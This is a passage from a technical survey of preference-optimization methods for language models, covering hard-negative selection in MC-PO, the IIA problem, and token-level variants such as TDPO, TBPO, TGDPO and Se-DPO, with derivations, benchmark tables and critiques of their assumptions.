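| Mistral-7B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 24.3 ± 0.4 | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 30.5 ± 0.2 |
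| Mistral-7B-SFT, Arena-Hard (%) | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 52.8 ± 2.0 | 52.9 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 29.1 ± 1.0 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 39.7 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard (%) | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 55.3 ± 0.6 | 63.8 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 65.3 ± 0.5 | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 72.6 ± 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard (%) | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 77.9 ± 1.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 | 77.7 ± 0.9 |

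MC-PO had a higher mean than DPO in every row. The largest gaps are for Mistral, but DPO's results there varied so much between seeds that three runs are too few to establish the size of those gaps. The gain on Arena-Hard for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT is more convincing. MC-PO's results also varied less than DPO's in all six rows, which may matter as much as the higher mean to a developer who can do only one run. CPO did better than MC-PO on Arena-Hard with the instruct model, though by less than CPO's own spread between seeds. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in that setting to the candidates being too alike, since one model generated them all.

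Using more negatives at once helped MC-PO more than it helped random choice. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT:

| Selection and benchmark | 1 negative | 2 negatives | 3 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 33.7 | 33.7 | 34.4 |
| MC-PO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Random, Arena-Hard (%) | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| MC-PO, Arena-Hard (%) | 63.8 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

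Running DPO on the preferred response paired with each candidate separately took four times as long and reached 34.2% and 59.6%, so MC-PO's advantage does not come simply from using more candidates. MC-PO adds about 30% to DPO's training time because it scores the pool.

A variant that always used the candidate with the lowest weight as the negative did worse than MC-PO and varied more between seeds. Always using the candidate with the highest weight did about as well as MC-PO when all five candidates were available. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues removed the highest-ranked candidates, and they conclude that MC-PO needs high-quality negatives. But each removal also left fewer candidates to choose from, so the test doesn't show whether lower quality or less choice caused the drop.

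In another test, they swapped two tokens in each preferred response and added the damaged copy to the candidates. When DPO used this copy as the rejected response, its win rates fell to 1.1% and 3.2%, an extreme case of the harm that very similar pairs can do. DPO with a random candidate as the rejected response reached 23.6% and 50.5%. MC-PO was more robust, reaching 29.0% and 58.1%, but it had scored 35.8% and 63.8% without the damaged copies.

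### Generating new responses during training

The online version of MC-PO divides training into three stages. Before each stage, the current model generates new responses, a ranking model picks the best as the preferred response, and the others become candidate negatives.

Chen and colleagues support this with a condition under which $\nabla \log \hat Z$ is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla \log Z_\theta$: $y_0$ must come from $p_\theta$ and the other responses from $\mu$. If $y_0$ is equally likely to be in any position, the probability of the whole set is

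$$\frac{\hat Z}{Z_\theta} \prod_{i=0}^{M} \mu(y_i)$$

Since $\nabla \log \hat Z = \nabla \hat Z / \hat Z$, the factor $\hat Z$ cancels in the average. This leaves the average of $\nabla \hat Z$ under $\mu$, divided by $Z_\theta$, which equals $\nabla \log Z_\theta$. Drawing one response from $p_\theta$ therefore removes all the bias that comes from taking the logarithm of an estimate, even with a single negative.

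However, the condition cannot explain why online training works. If the preferred response also comes from $p_\theta$, the average gradient of $-\hat r(y_0)$ exactly cancels $\nabla \log Z_\theta$, so the model learns nothing on average. Online MC-PO learns because it selects the best of several responses, and this selection breaks the condition.

The comparison with online DPO, which picks its negative at random, is also mixed. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, online MC-PO and online DPO both reached 72.63% on AlpacaEval 2, so the gain over offline training on that benchmark seems to come from the new responses and their labels. On Arena-Hard, online MC-PO scored 77.7% and online DPO scored 73.3%.

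### When a negative is a good answer

The kernel depends only on the model's probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a convincing mistake from a good answer. When the preferred response becomes more probable, a paraphrase of it is likely to become more probable too, and the kernel then draws that paraphrase more often. The paraphrase is a false negative, because the loss lowers its score when the score should be high. Discarding Nectar's second-ranked response lowers this risk but does not remove it.

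The exact full-space loss counts every paraphrase of the preferred response as an alternative, so it penalises good answers too. Estimating the sum more accurately would not fix this.

The damage depends on how the responses are labeled. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compare a response's actual win rate in the data with the win rate that the model's implicit rewards predict. If training could adjust each response separately, a gradient step would raise a response's probability when its actual win rate is above the predicted one and lower it when it is below. Suppose raters would choose a paraphrase over the preferred response half the time. If raters compared the two repeatedly, training would settle at equal implicit rewards. If the dataset always lists the paraphrase as rejected, its actual win rate is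 zero, and every step lowers its probability.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Near-duplicates also cause trouble when human raters choose from a longer list. The softmax over several responses assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, "dog" and "cat" should each get half the choices. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' choices between two words and leave "dog" with half. But a softmax that gives all three words the same score predicts that "dog" will fall to one third.

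The assumption can make training favour the less popular answer. Suppose 60% of raters like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and every list contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. If the two popular answers split their 60% evenly, each gets 30% of the choices, while the unpopular one gets 40%. A softmax fitted to these shares gives the unpopular answer the higher reward, by $\log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29$. If all three answers were equally likely before training and the reward is DPO's implicit reward with $\beta = 0.1$, the unpopular answer becomes about 18 times as likely as each popular one. Direct comparisons between one answer of each kind would give the popular one the higher reward, by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

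Xu and colleagues prove a general version for DPO with three or more options per list. In their formulation, the pull towards the reference model weakens as data accumulate. If support for the popular kind is below its average share of the options in mixed lists, the policy ends up writing only the other kind as the dataset grows. When the model that writes the options produces the popular kind 80% of the time, the popular kind needs 66% support to avoid this with lists of four, whereas the threshold for pairs is always 50%. A model that already writes mostly popular answers therefore makes the failure more likely.

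They also observed the failure in a reward model trained on answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated raters preferred GPT-4's fuller answers to GPT-3.5's short ones about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the raters' favourite in about 70% of test pairs when trained on pairs, but in fewer than half when trained on lists of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer. GPT-4's answers made up 75% of each list but received only about 70% of the choices.

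Xu and colleagues suggest converting each list into pairs, but caution that this may have flaws of its own. The obvious conversion, pairing the chosen answer with each of the others, does not help in the example with three answers. The unpopular answer beats each popular one in 40% of lists and loses to it in 30%, so its lead is still 0.29. Choosing one negative at random gives the same result, and MC-PO's kernel would reduce the lead only to about 0.19. Complete rankings would solve the problem here, since 60% of raters would rank both popular answers above the unpopular one. Nectar has complete rankings, but MC-PO uses them only to choose the preferred response and discard the runner-up.

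### Filtering by reward models and verifiers

A separate measure of quality, such as a reward, can keep good answers out of the negatives. *HPS* (2025) defines hard negatives as responses that closely resemble the preferred one but have a lower reward, and gives them more weight in the loss.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how bad a negative should be. They sampled 200 responses per prompt from the model, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on pairs from different points in the score distribution. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best pairing took the preferred response from two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one from two below. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than the usual pairing of the best response with the worst. When the rejected response was one standard deviation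 above the mean, the win rate was 34.63%.

This does not contradict the MC-PO results, because the two methods rank responses by different scores. MC-PO selects responses that the policy has come to favour, while Xiao and colleagues select ones that an independent judge scores low, and a response can be both. The failure of near-top negatives supports the worry about false negatives, although Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the small difference in reward, which makes the pairs hard to learn from.

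They also found that the usual pairing stopped improving or got worse as they increased the sample from 5 to 200 responses. To fix this, they take the preferred response from the whole sample and the rejected one from five random responses. The lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the lowest of 200.

When answers can be checked, a verifier can replace the reward model. *RoseRAG* (2025) trains a small model to answer questions from retrieved documents. Its negative is the wrong answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The method still uses a hard negative, but first checks that the answer is wrong.

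*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) also pairs a verified correct answer with an incorrect one, but uses the model's own judgments of quality to choose the best correct answer and the worst incorrect one. With randomly chosen pairs, the log-probability gap between the two answers kept growing after test results had stopped improving. With self-judged pairs, test results kept improving for longer.

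A verifier can sort responses into positives and negatives, but only by what it can measure. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an action on a computer screen had its intended effect. It samples five responses per case and sorts them by whether the final verdict is right, which yielded 559 usable pairs from 880 cases. A response with the right verdict can still contain a wrong explanation, and one with the wrong verdict may contain sound reasoning. The DPO loss lowers the probability of the whole negative response, including any sound reasoning in it.

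### Preferred responses may matter more

Pan and colleagues varied the two halves of a preference pair separately. They used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt into quality levels, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different combinations. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for UltraFeedback prompts, where the model scored 12.7% before training:

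| Response that varies | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, paired with the best (%) | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | |
| Preferred, paired with the worst (%) | | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 3 points, while changing the preferred one moved it by almost 11. This suggests that improving preferred responses may help more than improving rejected ones, though it doesn't test hard negatives in MC-PO's sense, since the levels describe quality and not the policy's probabilities. The rejected response's gradient can also have a strong effect even if its quality has a weak one. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that rejected responses dominate the DPO loss, and propose limiting their influence.

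Pan and colleagues also analysed training in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the negatives. When implicit rewards are small, the DPO loss pushes every negative down with a strength of about one half. Because the negatives come from the policy itself, these pushes average to zero. What remains is approximately the gradient of

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \left( -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right)$$

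which is supervised fine-tuning with a weak penalty for leaving the reference model. In their experiments, this form of online DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for further supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses. On another dataset, Open Assistant 2, the two methods scored 19.0% and 18.7%.

Online training helps more when the preferred responses also improve. In their study of sampling quality, Kim and colleagues replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own, using a reward model to pick the best of several. After two rounds, the model won 58.6% of comparisons with a model trained on the original data.

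*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why repeated rounds can help. It analyzes a version in which the current policy writes both responses and a rater compares them. Each round brings the policy closer to the target, so the next round's comparisons are more informative about the responses that matter. In a simplified model with linear scores and Bradley-Terry raters, the number of comparisons needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With data only from the initial policy, it grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the first number and multiplies the second by at least 100. The result assumes large enough batches and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which a reward model used in place of people may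 not do.

Adding one model-written negative to each existing pair takes less computation. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) uses the response that the reference model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. No one checks whether that response is bad, but the penalty on it applies only while the policy assigns the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. The method improved length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by a relative 5.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

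Adding more negatives from the same source eventually helps little. On visual tasks, *PerPO* (2025) reports steady gains as the number of sampled responses rises from 2 to 20, but the gains level off, which the paper attributes to a loss of diversity among the negatives.

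## Split the comparison into tokens

A full-space loss has about $V^L$ alternatives, while a single prefix has only $V$ possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,256, comparing tokens separately at 100 positions involves about 13 million terms instead of $10^{511}$. But raters label whole responses, so a token-level loss needs a rule for applying one label to hundreds of tokens.

### The token rewards in DPO

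A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so its implicit reward is a sum:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \hat r_k, \qquad \hat r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid h_k)}$$

Here $h_k$ is the prefix before token $k$. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO implicitly learns a reward for each token, which gives each of these terms its own meaning. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result.

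The argument treats writing as a series of decisions. Let $r_k$ be the reward for token $k$, with the rewards adding up to $r(x,y)$. All of them may be zero except the last. Let $U(h)$ be the value of a prefix, meaning the most reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, that any policy can expect to collect from there on. For the best policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid h_k)} = r_k + U(h_{k+1}) - U(h_k)$$

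The value $U(h)$ is $\beta$ times the log of a partition function with V terms, one for each possible next token. When we sum the token rewards of a response, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving $r(x,y) - U(x)$. The term $U(x)$ is the familiar $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

The four-response model shows the result. The reference model picks a as the first token 80% of the time, then picks either token with equal probability as the second. The reward is 1 for aa and 0 for the other responses, and $\beta$ is 1.

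| Response | Reward | Token reward, first position | Token reward, second position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.097 | 0.380 | 0.477 |
| ab | 0 | 0.097 | −0.620 | −0.523 |
| ba | 0 | −0.523 | 0 | −0.523 |
| bb | 0 | −0.523 | 0 | −0.523 |

Starting with b rules out the reward, so that token is assigned the whole loss and the tokens after it have no effect. Starting with a helps slightly. The total for aa differs from each of the other totals by exactly 1, the same as the difference in rewards.

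DPO already has token-level values, and it optimises the sequence-level objective exactly. But its loss constrains only the sums of those values over whole responses, so we cannot tell from one pair of responses which tokens made the preferred one better.

### Partition functions that do not cancel

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, set up a different problem at each prefix. Let $Q(h,v)$ be the reward to expect if token $v$ comes next and the reference model writes everything after it. Maximising the average of $Q$, with a KL penalty on the next-token distribution, gives

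$$\pi^*(v \mid h) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid h)\, e^{Q(h,v)/\beta}}{Z(h)}, \qquad Q(h,v) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid h)} + \beta \log Z(h)$$

The sum in $Z(h)$ has only V terms, but the values of $Q$ in them are unknown. $Z(h)$ also doesn't cancel between two responses to the same prompt, because their prefixes differ after the first token where the responses differ, and different prefixes have different partition functions. The cancellation within a response fails too, because $Q$ depends on what the reference model would go on to achieve, not on what the best policy would.

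Zeng and colleagues' solution, TDPO, subtracts from $Q$ its average over the reference model's next tokens. The difference is the advantage, $A(h,v)$, which measures how much better a token is than the reference model's usual choice. $Z(h)$ is the same for every token at a prefix, so the subtraction removes it and leaves

$$A(h,v) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid h)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

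This KL divergence averages over the reference model's tokens, whereas the penalty in the RLHF objective averages over the policy's. The advantages along a response add up to its reward minus the reward that the reference model expects at the prompt. That expected reward is the same for both responses, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \beta K_w - \beta K_l\big), \qquad K = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_k) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_k)\big)$$

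where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two whole responses, and $K_w$ and $K_l$ are the sums of the divergences at their prefixes.

In the four-response model, the best policy starts with the token a 86.8% of the time and follows it with another a 73.1% of the time. The implicit rewards of aa and ba then differ by 0.880. The divergence is 0.120 when the first token is a and zero when it is b, and the starting prefix contributes equally to both responses, so it cancels. Adding 0.120 to 0.880 gives 1.000, which matches the difference in reward.

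### A different best policy

The derivation is exact, but for a different objective from the RLHF objective. In the example, the best policy for the RLHF objective starts with `a` 88.1% of the time, not 86.8%. The gap can be much larger when a good answer needs several unusual tokens.

Suppose the reference model starts with a or b equally often. Every response that starts with b has a reward of 0.5. Of the reference model's responses that start with a, 10% have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for the RLHF objective starts with a 94% of the time, because it can then favour the completions with a reward of 1. TDPO's best policy starts with a only 2% of the time, since $Q$ is 0.1 for a and 0.5 for b. It would also favour the good completions after a, but it chooses the first token as if the reference model would write the rest.

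### The two versions of TDPO

The extra terms in the loss do not simply limit drift. The loss falls when the divergence shrinks at the rejected response's prefixes, but also when it grows at the preferred response's. Zeng and colleagues wanted to avoid the growth, so they made a second version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \alpha\, [\beta K_l - \text{sg}(\beta K_w)]\big)$$

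The stop-gradient operator sg keeps the value of $\beta K_w$ but blocks gradients through it. The parameter $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default, and setting it to zero gives DPO. These changes are reasonable, but the derivation no longer identifies the policy that minimizes the loss.

Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF. They measured accuracy against the test set's preferred responses and measured variety by the entropy of 25 sampled responses per prompt.

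| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| DPO with a forward KL penalty | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO, second version | 67.33 | 4.915 |

The first version accounts for most of the gain in variety, but nearly all the gain in accuracy comes with the changes that depart from the derivation. On movie reviews, raising $\alpha$ to 1 or more made the reward hard to improve.

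Later comparisons are less favourable. Zhu and colleagues trained four chat models with TDPO, and each scored within one point of DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. However, they trained these models with a KL scale of 0.01, one fiftieth of the default $\alpha$, which made the loss nearly identical to DPO. With a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, TDPO scored higher than DPO by 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.5 on Arena-Hard. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the published settings in *TokenRatio*. Averaged over six benchmarks, TDPO scored 1.7 points higher than DPO with Llama 3 8B and 0.9 lower with Mistral 7B.

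*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same KL difference to models that describe images. It takes the difference out of the logistic function and adds $\text{sg}(\beta K_w) - \beta K_l$ to the loss as a separate term. As printed, this reverses the effect, because minimising the term makes the model drift further at rejected prefixes, with no limit. Models trained with CHiP made fewer factual errors about images than those trained with DPO, but CHiP also compares text segments and altered images, so the overall result is weak evidence about the token term.

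### A preference at every position

TDPO adds up the tokens first and then makes one comparison per pair of responses. Nguyen and colleagues move the comparison inside the sum. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a Bradley-Terry preference at each position:

$$p(y_k^w \succ y_k^l) = \sigma\big(S(h_k^w, y_k^w) - S(h_k^l, y_k^l)\big)$$

The superscripts mark the preferred and the rejected response. The score $S$ is $Q$ in the version called TBPO-Q and the advantage $A$ in TBPO-A. Training matches a model ratio to the odds that the rejected response's token would win:

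$$R_k = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k^l \mid h_k^l)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k^w \mid h_k^w)}{\pi_\theta(y_k^w \mid h_k^w)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k^l \mid h_k^l)}\; w_k \right)^{\beta}$$

The state weight $w_k$ corrects for the difference between the two prefixes and does not depend on the tokens being compared. In TBPO-Q, $w_k$ is $Z(h_k^l)/Z(h_k^w)$. In TBPO-A, $\log w_k$ is the KL divergence at the rejected prefix minus the KL divergence at the preferred prefix, so TBPO-A uses the same quantities as TDPO, but one position at a time.

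In the four-response model with TDPO's best policy, the second token of both aa and ba is a. The log-ratios of these two tokens differ by 0.380 and the logs of the partition functions differ by 0.620, so $Q$ differs by 1 and $w_k$ is 0.54 in TBPO-Q. The advantages differ by 0.5, and $w_k$ is 0.89 in TBPO-A. TBPO-Q therefore gives the token in aa a 73% chance of winning, and TBPO-A gives it 62%. The two versions make different assumptions about preferences, although Nguyen and colleagues describe them as different estimates of the same correction.

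Neither weight can be computed exactly during training. TBPO-Q adds a small network to the language model's last layer to predict $\log Z(h)$, and blocks that network's gradient from reaching the language model. TBPO-A uses the current policy in place of the best one and estimates each KL divergence from samples.

TBPO can use any loss from the Bregman family that sequence-level BPO uses. With the default settings, and leaving out a constant, the formula reduces to

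$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{R_k + \log R_k}{4}$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response.

This loss always falls when $R_k$ falls, which creates a problem for the small network in TBPO-Q. Nguyen and colleagues give the network no separate target. If the network learns from the preference loss, it can lower that loss by giving high values to preferred prefixes and low values to rejected ones. It would then learn to recognise the better response, and its output need not be close to $\log Z(h)$.

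### Comparing tokens at the same position

The assumption works well when two responses differ only at the end, as in two answers to whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The shared tokens have identical prefixes, so their terms cancel. At the last token the prefixes are still the same, $w_k$ is 1, and the comparison is between the right number and the wrong one.

TBPO pairs tokens by position, so a small change in wording can misalign them. Suppose the preferred response is "The answer is 9.9." and the rejected one is "Well, the answer is 9.11." If each word, number and punctuation mark is one token, they have 5 and 7 tokens. TBPO pairs "The" with "Well" and "answer" with the comma, and it stops after five positions. 9.11 is the sixth token, so the error that decided the preference has no term in the loss. When the preferred response is longer, the tokens at its end get no training.

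Copying the label to every position is also questionable. Suppose both responses end with a full stop that was practically certain. Neither full stop is better than the reference model's usual choice, so both advantages are zero and TBPO-A predicts that each is equally likely to win. But the data still record a win for the preferred response. TBPO-Q handles this case better because $Q$ at the last token is the reward of the finished response, so the assumption agrees with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

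The proof that TBPO finds the best policy for TDPO's objective has a related weakness. It sets the probability that one partial response beats another to the product of its probabilities of winning at each position. If a response has a 60% chance of winning at each of two positions, it wins overall with probability 0.36 and loses with probability 0.16. These add up to only 0.52 because the product leaves out the cases in which the two positions disagree, which never occur when a rater gives one label per pair.

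The pairing of positions probably has little effect on training. The loss pushes the two tokens at position $k$ apart with a strength of $(R_k + 1)/4$, which is 0.50 at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $w_k = 1$, a log-ratio difference of 2.5 between the tokens reduces the strength only to 0.44. Almost every preferred token therefore gets the same upward push, and almost every rejected token the same downward push, regardless of pairing.

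The larger difference from DPO is that the push hardly weakens. Take two responses of 300 tokens, with a log-ratio difference of 0.1 at each position. Together these make the difference in implicit reward 3, which reduces DPO's push from 0.50 to 0.05. TBPO uses each position's small difference separately, so its push is still 0.50. The push never falls below 0.25, however well the model separates the tokens, so training has to be stopped some other way. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, stopped after a single pass through the data.

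### Results and ablations for TBPO

The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and also lists GSM8K separately. TIS-DPO, another token-level method, first trains two extra models to estimate how much each token matters.

| Method | Mistral 7B, average (%) | Llama 3 8B, average (%) | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K (%) | Training time relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
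| SFT | 55.59 | 63.82 | 68.67 | |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 74.20 | 1.00 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 | 73.22 | |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 75.10 | 1.33 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 | 75.12 | 3.04 |
| TBPO, $w_k = 1$ | | 68.37 | 76.23 | |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 78.92 | 1.54 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 79.22 | 1.41 |

TBPO has the best average for both models. It also won about two thirds of its comparisons with TDPO on MT-Bench, according to two judge models. On 200 prompts from HH-RLHF, TBPO-A beat the dataset's preferred response at least 96% of the time, compared with 86% to 88% for DPO, and its answers were shorter.

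Fixing the state weight at 1 removes the partition functions from the loss. That version still beats DPO by 2.1 points, and restoring the weight adds about as much again. So about half of the improvement doesn't come from handling the partition functions correctly. It could come from comparing tokens, but also from averaging over length, ignoring the end of the longer response or pushing at nearly constant strength. Sequence-level BPO scored below DPO here, though it was the researchers' own reimplementation. Pairing tokens from randomly chosen positions would be a simple test of whether the alignment matters.

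The two versions of TBPO score almost the same despite their different assumptions, which also suggests that the exact form of the weight is unimportant. Swapping the labels of 10% of training pairs reduced the averages to 67.47% and 67.63%. Both are still above DPO's score with clean labels, but Nguyen and colleagues did not train the other methods on the noisy data.

### Token weights from a trained DPO model

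Another group of methods keeps one comparison per pair of responses but lets some tokens count more than others. TGDPO, the method of Zhu and colleagues, first trains a model with ordinary DPO and records its token rewards, $\hat r_k^{\text{DPO}}$. It then trains a second model with the DPO loss, multiplying each token's log-ratio by a weight:

$$f_k = 1 + \alpha\, \hat r_k^{\text{DPO}} \;\text{ in preferred responses}, \qquad f_k = 1 - \alpha\, \hat r_k^{\text{DPO}} \;\text{ in rejected ones}$$

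A token that DPO made more likely gets extra weight in a preferred response and less in a rejected one. The weights have to be positive, so a token in a preferred response always gets an upward push, even if DPO made it less likely. (The paper incorrectly describes such tokens as losing probability.)

The derivation optimises each token for its own immediate reward, using prefixes from the dataset, and again produces a partition function at every prefix. Zhu and colleagues drop these functions because they do not depend on the policy being trained. For a single pair, they add a constant $\delta$ inside the logistic function, which does not change which policies score highest.

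This reasoning fails when a loss covers many comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the first of two responses 73% of the time, so the total inside the logistic function should be 1. If $\delta$ is 1, the difference between the weighted log-ratios should be 0. Without $\delta$, training drives that difference to 1. Zhu and colleagues use the same reasoning to add SimPO's target margin to their framework, as if the margin did not affect the optimum. Yet they tune it separately for each setting, with values from 0.5 to 3.0.

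The weights also seem too close to 1 to explain TGDPO's advantage over DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with one of the two reward models that supplied the labels, the token rewards use $\beta = 0.01$ and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Even a token whose log-probability changed by 10 then gets a weight of only 1.05 or 0.95. TGDPO should therefore behave almost like DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the value in TGDPO's main loss. But TGDPO reached 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO with that $\beta$ reached 34.8%. Either the token rewards were far larger than usual, or the formula does not fully describe the training runs.

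TGDPO was also more stable. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss levelled off, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 41.7% to 30.7% and SimPO's from 39.8% to 4.6%, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9%.

### Weights that change during training

In *Se-DPO* (August 2026), Zhao, Wang and Wu argue that weights from a finished model are out of date for a model still in training. Their method uses a small network to compute each token's weight, or credit $c_k$, from the size of the token's current implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution. High entropy means many tokens were plausible, which makes the reward a noisier signal. The credits in each response average 1, and training uses plain DPO for the first 4% of steps. Only 34% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit were the same at an early checkpoint and at the end of training.

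The network learns from the preference loss, so it can lower that loss without improving the policy. Suppose a preferred response has four tokens with implicit rewards of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. If the network gives each token equal credit, the total is 0.4. If it gives nearly all the credit to the first token, the total approaches 1.6, which lowers the loss even though the language model has not changed.

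The loss also doesn't match its derivation. Zhao and colleagues define credit as $c_k = \beta/\beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ is the penalty on drift at position $k$, so a token with high credit should have more freedom to leave the reference model. Their solution for the best policy multiplies the token's log-ratio by $\beta_k$, which gives $\hat r_k / c_k$, but the loss uses $c_k\, \hat r_k$. As a result, a token with high credit gets a stronger push, but its log-ratio is weighted as if drift there were penalized more.

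The table compares the token-weighting methods with DPO and TDPO. The reward models PairRM and ArmoRM supplied the labels. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates without length control.

| Model, labels and benchmark | DPO | TDPO | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 41.7 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM, Arena-Hard (%) | 30.4 | 30.2 | 34.3 | 42.6 |
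| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 40.8 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM, Arena-Hard (%) | 36.2 | 36.7 | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 29.6 | 30.3 | 35.8 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM, Arena-Hard (%) | 23.2 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 40.8 | 41.5 | 43.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM, Arena-Hard (%) | 26.4 | 27.0 | 30.7 | 29.6 |

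Se-DPO's gains with the 8-billion-parameter model are large. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it took about 7% longer to train than DPO. Its answers are longer, but it still leads DPO by 47.4% to 38.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and ArmoRM labels. Zhao and colleagues apparently copied the DPO and TGDPO scores from *TGDPO*, which reports identical numbers, so differences in the evaluation may contribute to the gap.

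The result is the opposite on MT-Bench, where Se-DPO scored 7.4 with PairRM labels and 6.9 with ArmoRM labels. DPO scored 8.0 and 8.2 with the same labels, and the model scored 7.9 before preference training. With PairRM labels, Se-DPO scored above 9 for writing and the humanities, but only 3.9 for mathematics, 4.5 for reasoning and 4.6 for coding.

The experiments on the 3-billion-parameter model give some support to the claim that credits should change. Freezing them after the initial phase gave 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.8% on Arena-Hard, barely better than DPO. Without freezing, the Arena-Hard score depends heavily on the length of that phase. It was 28.8% with the default of 4%, but fell below DPO's score with no initial phase (22.1%) and with one of 20% (22.8%). For the two smaller models, Zhao and colleagues trained Se-DPO with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters,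 so Se-DPO differs from the baselines in training method as well as loss.

### Weights that preserve the objective

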